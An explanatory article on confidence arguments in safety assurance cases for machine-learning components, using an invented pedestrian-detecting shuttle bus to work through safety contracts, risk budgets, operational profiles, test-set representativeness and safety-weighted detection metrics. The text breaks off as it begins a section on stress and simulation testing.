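# Confidence arguments for machine-learning evaluation: how to justify that a set of evaluation techniques is enough for a given system

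## What a confidence argument is and why machine learning needs one

A confidence argument is a written justification for believing a claim about a system. It is part of an assurance case, a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that the system has some property. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case, and writing and reviewing safety cases is a central part of safety work in many industries. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, particularly need confidence arguments because engineers have many techniques for evaluating a pedestrian detector or a language model but have not agreed which combinations of them are enough.

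In an invented example, a slow shuttle bus uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. The network scores 98% on a test set, meaning it finds the pedestrian in 98 of every 100 test images that show one. Strictly, the operator can conclude only that the network did this well on those images. The score could be lower on the street if the test images came from brighter days or a different camera. The average also doesn't show which pedestrians the network misses, and it matters whether the misses are spread evenly across all pedestrians or are mostly wheelchair users.

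*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) describes several limits of test sets. A test set gives an overall picture of performance, but it may not expose a systematic fault, such as a detector that relies too heavily on the lower half of the body. It probably shares the biases of the training data. A test set that reflects the ordinary mix of situations may therefore also contain few of the rare and dangerous ones.

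### The parts of an assurance case

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. In the definition that Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, take from an international standard, it sets limits on the value of some property and on the uncertainty about that value. Evidence is the record of something that people measured, analysed or observed, such as a set of test results. An assumption is a statement that the authors of the case accept without supporting it. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, given the assumptions, to the claim. For the invented bus, a case could run to four lines:

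- Claim: in the conditions in which the bus may run, the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians.
- Evidence: on the test set, the detector finds the pedestrian in 98% of the images that show one.
- Assumption: in service the bus meets the same kinds of people, light and weather as the test images show.
- Argument: each pedestrian appears in many images before the bus comes close, and one detection is enough to stop it, so the bus will miss very few people altogether.

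This is a poor case, and setting it out line by line makes the weakness easier to find. A network that overlooks a person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge will probably overlook the same person in the next image. Two images would cut the chance of missing someone to 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, only if the network's errors in successive images were independent.

Real cases have many layers of claims and need more exact top claims. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating domain (the conditions under which the system is designed to work) and the criteria for acceptable risk.

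Two graphical notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, draws claims as rectangles and evidence as circles, with arrows to show what supports what. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard, produces similar diagrams. Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) explains that CAE puts more stress on the written justification for each step. Neither notation makes an argument good, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that GSN only documents an argument and does not establish its truth.

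### Separating safety from confidence

Safety cases used to put everything into a single argument, and many still do. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) describes the problems with this. Writers usually included anything that could possibly bear on safety, which is almost everything. The arguments grew long and rambling, reviewers struggled to find the weak places, and writers sometimes left out necessary steps because nobody could see the gaps.

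Their remedy was to write two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, which are the events or states that can lead to harm. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. In software testing, for example, the testers may have used the wrong version of the software or marked the results against an answer key that contains mistakes, or a fault may have corrupted the results before anyone analysed them. None of these problems makes the system more dangerous. Likewise, a wrong label in the bus's test set doesn't make the bus less safe, but it gives people less reason to believe the 98%, so it belongs in the confidence argument.

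The two arguments meet at assurance claim points. An assurance claim point is a marked place in the safety argument, drawn in GSN as a small black square, where the author must supply a confidence argument. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard made these points part of the notation. Hawkins and colleagues attached them to three kinds of assertion:

- Asserted context. Whenever authors bring in background information, such as a list of hazards or a description of the operating domain, they assert that it is suitable and free of errors. In the bus case, the assumption about people, light and weather is an assertion of this kind.
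- Asserted evidence, which the GSN literature calls an asserted solution. Authors who cite a test report assert that it is enough to support the claim directly above it. The report has to be trustworthy, with correct labels and the right software version. It also has to be appropriate, and a faultless test on images from a car's low camera may still be the wrong test for a bus.
- Asserted inference. Authors who break a claim into smaller claims assert that the smaller ones, if true, are enough to establish it. The bus case depends on a step from single images to whole encounters with pedestrians. A million more images with perfect labels would leave that step as doubtful as it is now.

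At each point the author has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are good grounds for the assertion, and that the author has looked for the remaining gaps in knowledge and found them too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. Their example is a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument relies on the pump's design document. The word processor might have corrupted the document, but they accept this gap because users have reported no such defects and tests of the pump itself would reveal a wrong description. A patient might also have altered the pump, so that it no longer matches the document. For this gap they rely on the lack of reports of tampering and on the pump's own consistency checks.

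No author can close every gap. Hawkins and colleagues propose matching the effort to the risk each gap carries, and they concede that defending every assertion in a large case may be impractical. Their evidence for the benefits of separating the confidence argument from the safety argument is slight, since they report only that preliminary experience produced clearer arguments and a smaller safety argument. But the distinction doesn't depend on that experience, because resolving doubts about a test report takes different work from resolving doubts about the brakes.

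### Two levels of probability

The claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians contains a probability, and the strength of an assessor's belief in that claim is another. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the treatment of probabilities within the claim "internal" and the assessment of belief in the claim "external". The miss rate is a property of the detector in its surroundings and could be measured by counting misses for long enough. Confidence is people's judgement about whether the claim is true, and it depends on what they know.

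A little arithmetic shows what happens to someone who reads only the number in the claim. Suppose that the assessors of the invented bus are 90% confident that the miss rate is 1 in 1,000, and that if they are wrong the true rate is 2 in 100. Over both possibilities, the chance that the detector misses the next pedestrian is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029,

or nearly 3 in 1,000. More than two thirds of this comes from the doubt about the claim. If the developer improved the claimed rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, and confidence stayed at 90%, the total would fall only to about 2.1 in 1,000. Raising confidence to 99% while leaving the claimed rate alone would bring it down to about 1.2 in 1,000.

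Confidence in a detector can change separately from its performance. Further testing may raise confidence in a detector that has not changed. Retraining may lower the miss rate but also lower confidence, because the old tests were run on a different network.

People disagree about whether to put a number on confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers can help, provided the assessors have first checked the logic of the argument and looked for reasons to doubt it. They cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood "fair chance" differently, with serious consequences. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had raised serious concerns about the seals. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in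 assurance cases?* and found that they preferred qualitative methods. The most common were peer review, searching for specific reasons for doubt, and checklists. A confidence argument can be useful without a number, and Hawkins and colleagues left quantification to those who see a benefit in it.

### Why standards could list techniques for conventional software

Developers of conventional safety-critical software seldom have to justify their choice of techniques from first principles, because a standard gives them a list. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns each safety requirement an integrity level from A to D, with D for the highest risk. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the standard. At each level, the standard highly recommends a method, recommends it, or makes no recommendation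 for or against it. At level C, for example, it highly recommends that software degrade gracefully after an error by keeping the most important functions running. At level D, it also highly recommends independent parallel software. Other industries use similar scales, such as levels A to E in DO-178C, the guidelines for software in commercial aircraft, and levels 1 to 4 in IEC 61508, the general industrial standard.

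Such lists rest on a premise, stated by Salay and Czarnecki, that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. The premise concerns how people build software and does not require anyone to measure an error rate. The evidence for it comes mostly from experience. Rushby recounts that early assurance methods came from accident investigations, after which an industry wrote down the practices that would prevent a recurrence. DO-178C contains 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements.

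DO-178C does not explain why its objectives are sufficient. Rushby tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the part that covers the review of high-level software requirements. The main argument rests on two objectives: the software requirements must include everything the system requirements demand, and they must include nothing else. Rushby reads some of the other five objectives, such as the one that requirements be verifiable, as ways of raising confidence in these two. On this reading, the committee had a confidence argument in mind but did not write it down. The omission does little harm as long as new software resembles the old. When the technology changes, developers cannot easily tell which objectives still serve their purpose, or what could replace them.

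### Why the lists fail for learned components

Conventional verification compares software with its specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian, which is partly why developers train networks on examples. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite and may be unrepresentative, while a specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases. Training also does not verify the network, since it fits the network to those same examples.

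Learned components are also opaque. An engineer can find faulty logic by reading conventional code, but people cannot read the knowledge in a neural network this way. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 still applies despite each obstacle. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged over the four integrity levels.

| Condition | Share of verification methods that still apply | Share of testing methods that still apply |
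|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

The estimates treat each obstacle separately, but a neural pedestrian detector faces both. Opacity alone barely affects testing, which helps explain why the case for a learned component tends to rest so heavily on test results. Better tools for inspecting networks would improve the second row but would not supply the missing specification. An earlier assessment, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), found that about 40% of the standard's techniques for individual software units do not apply to learned components at all. It suggested that a standard could state a technique's intent and required maturity instead of its details.

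A committee could write a new list for machine learning, but it would lack the long record that supports the old ones. In 2019, Burton and colleagues found no industry consensus on which combination of techniques developers should use to evaluate learned components in automated driving. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reported that there was still none, and that safety standards for machine learning were still in development. It added that without a consensus, a critic can question the validity of the evidence itself. The developer then has to defend the choice of test as well as its result.

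### The 2019 proposal

Burton and colleagues proposed that future standards use confidence arguments. Their safety case for a learned component has six assurance claim points. Two concern the surrounding system: whether the assumptions about its operating domain and its other parts are valid, and whether the performance required of the component is enough for the system to be safe. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the performance evidence. They also give formulas that relate a measurement to the required performance, and four questions to ask about any evaluation technique, which they try out on a pedestrian recognition network.

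They had two uses in mind. In one, the standard still recommends particular techniques, but a confidence argument explains what each contributes and under which conditions. This would supply the rationale that Rushby found missing from DO-178C. If a standard recommended tests with partly hidden pedestrians, the developers of the bus could read why and check whether the reason holds on their route.

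In the other, the standard prescribes no particular set of techniques, and developers may combine any they like if a confidence argument justifies the combination for their system. Context matters because a detector that is adequate on a slow bus may be inadequate on a fast car. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues present a pattern for arguing that a learned model satisfies specific safety requirements in a defined operating context. Evidence of good general performance is not enough to support that claim.

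These uses differ mainly in who does the reasoning. A committee that explains its recommended techniques does the work once for many developers, but it cannot foresee every system. If developers justify their own combination, the argument can fit the system closely, but every project has to produce one and every assessor has to judge it on its merits. Burton and colleagues proposed the idea for future standards and did not test it in one. Leaving the argument to developers who want their product on the road is risky, because they can write a fluent one without overcoming confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Rushby considers this bias one of the main difficulties in evaluating any assurance case.

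## Turning the system's needs into a testable claim

The case for the invented bus includes the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, but no reason for that number. A detector can meet a threshold that has nothing to do with safety. Developers therefore start with the whole system. They describe where it will operate, find the hazards the learned component contributes to, and give the component a share of the tolerable risk. Then they choose a measurable property and set the value it must reach. They usually repeat these steps, because a new hazard can change the operating domain and an unreachable threshold can force a redesign.

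### The operating domain and its hazards

A description of the operating domain is useful if somebody on the street could check whether the bus is inside it. "Good weather" is too vague for that. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) described the domain of a self-parking car more exactly. They listed the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the surroundings each ability depends on, such as weather and light. They then took one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, and traced the events that lead to it and follow from it. From each event they identified measurable conditions. They divided fog into five bands of visibility, from more than 1,610 metres down to less than 60, and rain into three bands in centimetres per hour.

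They also used simulations to adjust the limits automatically. At least one resulting rule looks odd because, when the sun is low, it accepts dim vehicle lighting but rejects bright lighting. An engineer would want to know why before relying on the rule.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines two established methods to find hazards. In a hazard and operability study, engineers examine each data flow in the system and ask what would happen if a value were missing, wrong or late. The engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes underneath. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough.

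The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. If its neural network misclassifies an object, the vehicle may navigate erratically and come too close to the equipment it is inspecting. Possible remedies include acoustic guidance and keeping the greatest safe distance whenever the network is uncertain. These remedies can create new requirements, so the engineers repeat the study.

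For the bus, "no value" means the detector never reports a pedestrian who is there, and "too late" means it reports one only when the bus can no longer stop. A wrong value could be a report of a pedestrian who isn't there. The bus would then brake, and standing passengers might fall. A full case would also need a limit on these false alarms, partly because developers can make a detector miss fewer people by letting it raise more false alarms. This example covers only missed pedestrians.

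### From tolerable risk to the component's share

Engineering alone cannot settle how much risk is tolerable. Dong and colleagues list some of the principles regulators use to decide. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, taking into account the cost of reducing it further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many learned systems, Dong and colleagues favour comparison with average human performance. In the underwater example, the humans would be divers and remote operators, but records of how often they fail may not exist, and the case study sets no figure.

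Road vehicles have better statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) follows an example from ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. An emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, and the car behind may hit the braking car. To set a benchmark from how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions, developers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions, and may apply a safety factor. A car with the system must, on average, travel at least the resulting distance between false alarms.

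This comparison is cautious because most false alarms would not cause a collision. But it is also generous because it assumes the system prevents every rear-end collision, and real systems prevent only some. The result is an acceptance criterion that applies regardless of the test method. Developers still have to turn it into a validation target, such as a distance to drive in trials and a number of events that counts as a pass.

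Suppose a comparison of this kind gives the operator of the invented bus a budget of 1 dangerous miss per 100,000 hours. A dangerous miss is an encounter in which nothing on the bus detects the pedestrian in time. The bus has 10 pedestrian encounters an hour, or 1,000,000 in 100,000 hours, so the bus as a whole may miss 1 in 1,000,000.

The bus may also have a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, which can stop the bus without the camera. A dangerous miss then requires both to fail:

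camera's miss rate × share of those misses in which the lidar also fails ≤ 1 in 1,000,000

The highest miss rate that satisfies this is the camera detector's target failure probability, the highest failure probability per demand that the system can tolerate from the component. Here, a demand is one encounter with a pedestrian.

| Design and surroundings | When the camera misses, the lidar fails in | The camera may miss |
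|---|---|---|
| Separate lidar stop | 1 of 1,000 cases | 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Separate lidar stop, but fog defeats both sensors | 1 of 100 cases | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| No lidar | no lidar to help | 1 in 1,000,000 encounters |

The detector has the same weights, training data and test results in all three rows, but the requirement differs by a factor of 1,000, so the amount of test data needed and the suitable evaluation techniques also differ.

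The row with fog shows why the lidar's reliability in good conditions is the wrong figure to use. Suppose that the lidar fails in 1 of 1,000 cases when the air is clear. Suppose also that a tenth of the camera's misses happen in fog, and that the lidar fails in about 9 of every 100 of those. Over all the camera's misses, the lidar then fails in

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01,

or 1 in 100. Anyone who multiplied the clear-air figures for the two sensors would allow the camera ten times too many misses. Engineers can make the same mistake with a fault tree, because they may multiply the probabilities under an AND gate only if the failures are independent.

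How to divide the budget is also a design decision. This example allocates all of it to undetected pedestrians, whereas a real case would reserve some for failures of the brakes and the control software. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try several divisions and look for the most practical one. For example, adding a lidar may well be easier than making the camera a thousand times better.

### The safety contract

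Developers can write the component's part of the bargain as a safety contract, which states what the component guarantees whenever listed assumptions hold. Burton and colleagues express it in a formula, which in slightly different notation is

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

I is the set of all possible inputs, M is the learned component, and M(i) is its output for input i. In words, for every input that meets the assumptions A, the output must meet the guarantees G.

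For the bus, one input could be the whole series of images from one encounter. The assumptions might be a clean lens, a speed of at most 18 km/h, a minimum visibility, and a pedestrian who does not step out from behind a van at the last moment. If the bus takes a second to react at 18 km/h and then brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², it travels 5 metres before braking and another 5 metres before it stops. The guarantee could then be that the detector reports the pedestrian in three successive images before the bus is 10 metres away. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian safety, uses a similar measure. It counts a collision as avoided only if the vehicle perceives the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking, and it requires three consecutive frames to prevent false alarms.

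A guarantee about encounters is easier to connect to harm than one about images. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) recommends starting from behavioural competencies, which describe what a vehicle must be able to do and how well. Both a safety engineer and a machine-learning engineer can understand a competency such as "stops for a person in its path", and they can work out together what the detector must do to support it.

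The contract's guarantees don't cover inputs that violate its assumptions. If the assumptions exclude thick fog, the rest of the system has to keep the bus out of it. Stricter assumptions make the detector easier to develop but leave more for the rest of the system to handle.

A single input that meets the assumptions and violates the guarantees is enough to break the contract:

∃ i ∈ I: A(i) ∧ ¬G(i, M(i)).

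Burton and colleagues point out that testers can use this formula as a goal and search for such inputs. For a pedestrian detector they will almost certainly find some, so the strict contract is too much to ask. The probabilistic form asks only that failures be rare enough:

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ 1 − p,

where p is the target failure probability and the inputs occur as often as they do in real use. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* makes this weighting explicit. If Op(i) is the probability that i is the next input, the left-hand side is the sum of Op(i) over all inputs that meet both A and G, divided by the sum of Op(i) over all inputs that meet A. The function Op is the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs.

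The profile can decide whether the same detector passes. Suppose that the bus's detector misses 2 in 10,000 pedestrians by day and 50 in 10,000 at dusk. If a tenth of encounters happen at dusk, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00068,

which is within the target of 1 in 1,000. In winter, with three tenths of encounters at dusk, it rises to 0.00164 and the detector fails. Even when it passes, people who walk at dusk are 25 times as likely to go undetected. If the operator finds that unacceptable, the contract needs a separate guarantee for dusk.

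### From the contract to a measurement

Nobody can observe every encounter the bus will ever have. Testers take a sample s and compute some measure E(s), such as the share of tests passed. To use the result, as Burton and colleagues write, developers have to defend an implication:

E(s) > measurement target ⇒ probability of meeting G > contract performance.

The contract performance is the performance the system needs in use, and the measurement target is the pass mark for the tests. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates.

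Part of the gap comes from the sample. A simple failure rate treats every test input as equally likely, but on the street some inputs are more common than others. Dong and colleagues show the effect on a small artificial problem, in which a network sorts points in a square into classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated the failure rate in each. The average was 0.30% when every cell had equal weight. It rose to 0.49% when they weighted the cells by how often inputs fall into them, because the network's errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common. The error rate on the ordinary test set was 1.8%.

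The gap can also come from measuring the wrong property. Testers often cannot check the guarantee itself, so they measure something they believe correlates with it, such as robustness to image noise. They must justify that belief separately, even if the sample is perfect.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how to account for some of these doubts when setting the threshold that a test must meet. Their invented example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The target probability that it misses a stop sign without warning the rest of the system is 0.002. False alarms and misses that the component flags as doubtful don't count. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the component must have fewer than 149 unflagged misses. This limit is well below the 200 that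 a rate of 0.002 would give, to allow for chance in the sample.

The car may leave Germany, however, or the signs may change. Kläs and colleagues put the probability of use outside the intended scope at 0.0005 and assume the worst, that the component always fails there. The limit for testing becomes stricter, but checks during operation can relax it again:

| What the calculation includes | Highest failure probability allowed in testing | The same, if 1 in 1,000 test labels is wrong |
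|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the intended scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also a check that detects 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also a location check that catches about half of the use outside the scope | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The last column is again for the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss. With testing only, there must then be fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149.

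These figures illustrate a method and are not evidence about any real component. The probability of use outside the scope depends largely on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues also give no numerical credit to the more advanced methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope to test them on. A location check is different because developers can estimate how often it works.

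The method makes strict targets much harder to meet. If 5 in 10,000 of the invented bus's encounters fell outside its operating domain, they would use up half of the 1 in 1,000 allowed for the camera when the lidar is working. They would exceed the 1 in 10,000 allowed when fog makes both sensors fail, so no test result could establish that claim. Wrong labels at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have the same effect. More testing would not help until the developers rechecked the labels or found a way to keep the bus inside its domain.

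### When the metric does not match the harm

Burton and colleagues' requirements for a pedestrian detector include a limit on the percentage of false negatives per frame (a single image). But harm happens per encounter, and a per-frame rate is hard to convert into a per-encounter rate because misses cluster across frames, as with the dark coat in front of the dark hedge. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this clustering to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a car's distance or its black paint, which absorbs lidar pulses.

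Two detectors for the bus could both find the pedestrian in 98% of images but differ in how often they miss a person entirely. If one makes its errors at random, it would almost never miss someone in all of 30 images. The other finds 49 of every 50 people in all their images and never finds the fiftieth, so it misses 1 in 50 encounters, which is 20 times the rate allowed by the most generous of the three targets. The score per image can also be too harsh. A detector that finds everyone within 30 metres and no one farther away would fail in many images but still stop a slow bus in time.

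Ordinary metrics also give all errors equal weight. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that correspond to real objects, recall is the share of real objects that it finds, and the F1 score combines the two. In a street scene from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the detector found five of nine objects and made no false reports, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 56%. It missed a cyclist in a position where a collision would probably have been fatal, and the paper's proposed safety metric gave the scene a score of 0. Recall would have been the same if all four missed objects had been parked cars on the far side of the road.

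Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, made a larger comparison. Their safety score depends on how soon and how closely the paths of the vehicle and a missed object would meet, and on how badly a collision would injure people. It gives the most serious miss 16 times the ordinary weight and the next most serious 4 times. On 159 accident scenarios with 4,995 frames, mean recall was 0.950 and mean F1 was 0.974. The safety score for objects, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged 0.697 and fell as low as 0.019. In one scenario, the detector overlooked a car approaching from the left until the two vehicles collided. There, F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while the safety score dropped from 0.74 to 0.04.

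The study shows that performance and safety scores can diverge badly, but it provides little evidence of how often they do in ordinary traffic. Every scenario ended in a collision, and Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical sensor models that they could set to produce dangerous misses. They report that the two scores agreed in most scenarios. They chose the weights of 16 and 4 themselves, and nobody has shown that these weights correspond to injuries.

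In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) tested nine trained detectors on recordings from real streets, though only for cars. They gave more weight to cars that were near or on course to pass close by soon, and tried 1,500 settings for what counts as near, close and soon. They compared each resulting ranking of the detectors with the one from average precision, the usual summary score. The rankings differed in 567 settings when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the car's true position, and in 1,425 when the limit was 4 metres.

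Many of these detectors were already nearly equal. In one of the settings with the greatest changes, the best detector had an average precision of 0.889 and the second-best 0.886. With the danger weights, the second detector scored higher, 0.929 to 0.926. So the choice of metric may matter little when choosing between two good detectors. It matters more for a confidence argument, which requires an actual miss rate for dangerous cases, and a ranking doesn't provide one.

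The usual definition of a correct detection can differ from what safety requires. Detectors draw a box around each pedestrian, and a common rule accepts the box if it overlaps enough with one that a human drew. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) suggests defining a detection as safe only if the detector's box contains the whole of the human's box. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, a box that covers 60% of a pedestrian passes the common rule, although the bus may then steer too close to the rest of the person. The rule also rejects a box more than twice the right size, which may be safe. Once developers have stated which error is dangerous, they may be able to fix it without retraining, for example by enlarging every box.

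### Assumptions that nobody checks

When contracts divide the work between teams, one team can rely on an assumption that another team doesn't meet. The camera team may assume that the lidar covers foggy days, while the lidar team assumes that the bus doesn't run in fog. Burton and colleagues' two assurance claim points about the surrounding system guard against this, but they require arguments based on information that the detector's developers seldom have.

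Someone also has to check that the assumptions hold while the system runs. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes earlier work in which engineers attach safety requirements and measures to each of a vehicle's capabilities so that the vehicle can monitor them. It also describes a method for deriving monitoring requirements from the safety case. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed current weather and light measurements into a model that updates the confidence in the parking car's detector. On the bus, a visibility sensor could trigger a stop when the fog gets too thick.

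The assumption about the lidar is harder to check. If the lidar misses 1 in 100 of the pedestrians the camera misses, but the developers assume it misses 1 in 1,000, the camera's target is ten times too lenient. The developers cannot find this error in the two sensors' logs, because a pedestrian both sensors missed does not appear in them. The operator would need a separate record, such as footage from cameras along the route or trials with dummies in fog.

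## Judging what each evaluation technique can show

Once developers have a safety contract, they have to choose how to check it. Burton and colleagues ask four questions about any evaluation technique:

- Faults: can the technique, with the samples it uses, reveal the faults that would violate the contract?
- Relevance: does the measurement rise and fall with the performance that the contract demands?
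- Representativeness: do the samples resemble the inputs that the component will meet in use?
- Extrapolation: does the result hold for the whole input domain, including inputs that cause failures for reasons nobody has identified?

A technique may answer one question well and another badly. If the operator of the hypothetical bus pulls dummies in dark coats across the road at dusk, the trial may reveal a fault that 10,000 ordinary street images would not. But the trial cannot show how often the bus will fail to detect a pedestrian, because few real pedestrians wear dark coats and cross at dusk.

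Burton and colleagues applied the questions to test sets and to one method of robustness verification, but the questions suit other techniques too. Each technique also relies on an assumption that may be false, and developers should know in advance what they would see if it were false.

### Held-out testing

In held-out testing, developers train the component on part of the data and count its errors on the rest. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) names three properties that the test data need: nobody used them during development, they represent the intended use, and their labels are correct. Labels are the easiest of these to check. In the paper's example, a program flags traffic-sign images whose labels look wrong, and a person reviews them.

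The technique does best on relevance, since a detector's failure to find a person in a realistic image is direct evidence of a weakness. Representativeness is harder to establish, and the best-known evidence on it comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new images from the same sources and gave the labellers the same instructions. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. It should have stayed about the same if the original test scores meant what people took them to mean.

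They split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

Here L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images behind them. The last bracket is chance in drawing the new sample, which could account for only about 1 point on ImageNet. The first is the effect of years of tuning classifiers to the old test set. If that had been the cause, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, but they lost the least. On ImageNet,

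new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%,

so each point gained on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two populations. Recht and colleagues could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

Part of that difference came from the experiment itself. Recht and colleagues had tried to match old and new images by how often people accepted the label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this matching introduced a bias. When they remeasured the acceptance rates and corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from images that show several objects, a possibility Anzaku (2024) discusses in *Leveraging Human-Machine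 Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. *LAION-C* (2025) describes the models as doing only slightly worse on the new ImageNet images, and adds that the generalisation of newer models trained on web-scale data has not been well explored.

Even a small drop in accuracy matters to a safety case, which depends on the errors that remain. The best CIFAR-10 classifier had the smallest drop in the study, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. A detector with a target of 1 miss in 1,000 cannot tolerate such an increase.

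The classifiers' ranking hardly changed, which suggests that a test set can help developers choose between models even when the absolute scores it gives are wrong. Rankings have been less stable for pedestrian detectors. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found that specialised detectors did well on the dataset they were trained on but poorly on others, where a general-purpose detector did much better. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), found that a general-purpose detector beat most of the specialised ones when training and test images came from different datasets.

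Recent work confirms that detectors transfer badly. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same type of detector on four datasets in turn and tested each result on all four. Two of the datasets show street scenes from vehicles: Cityscapes, and BDD100K, which has more night, rain and snow. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1:

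| Trained on | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.402 | 0.025 |
| BDD100K | 0.275 | 0.298 |

The detector trained on Cityscapes had the best score on its own dataset but was almost useless on the other. Training on more images does not always fix this. In *Descriptor* (2026), a comparison of datasets for driving and pedestrian detection, models trained on one of the largest datasets did poorly on the others. The problem also occurs with data other than images. In *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, De Candido (2023) trained networks to predict lane changes from vehicle movements and found that accuracy fell by up to 70% when networks trained on one highway dataset were tested on another.

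These are large shifts, and a developer who collects test images on the bus's own route with the bus's own camera should see a smaller one. The developer can check this by repeating Recht and colleagues' experiment on a small scale, with new images taken on the route a few months later. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, the old test set did not represent the route, or no longer does.

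### Stress and simulation testing

In a stress test, developers choose difficult conditions, such as fog or children running out from behind vans, and measure how performance changes as the conditions get worse. In a simulation, they generate the scenes by computer, which is cheaper and endangers nobody. According to the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, developers may test the component in the real system, in a simulator or in a mix of the two, but they must also specify and verify their assumptions about the environment.

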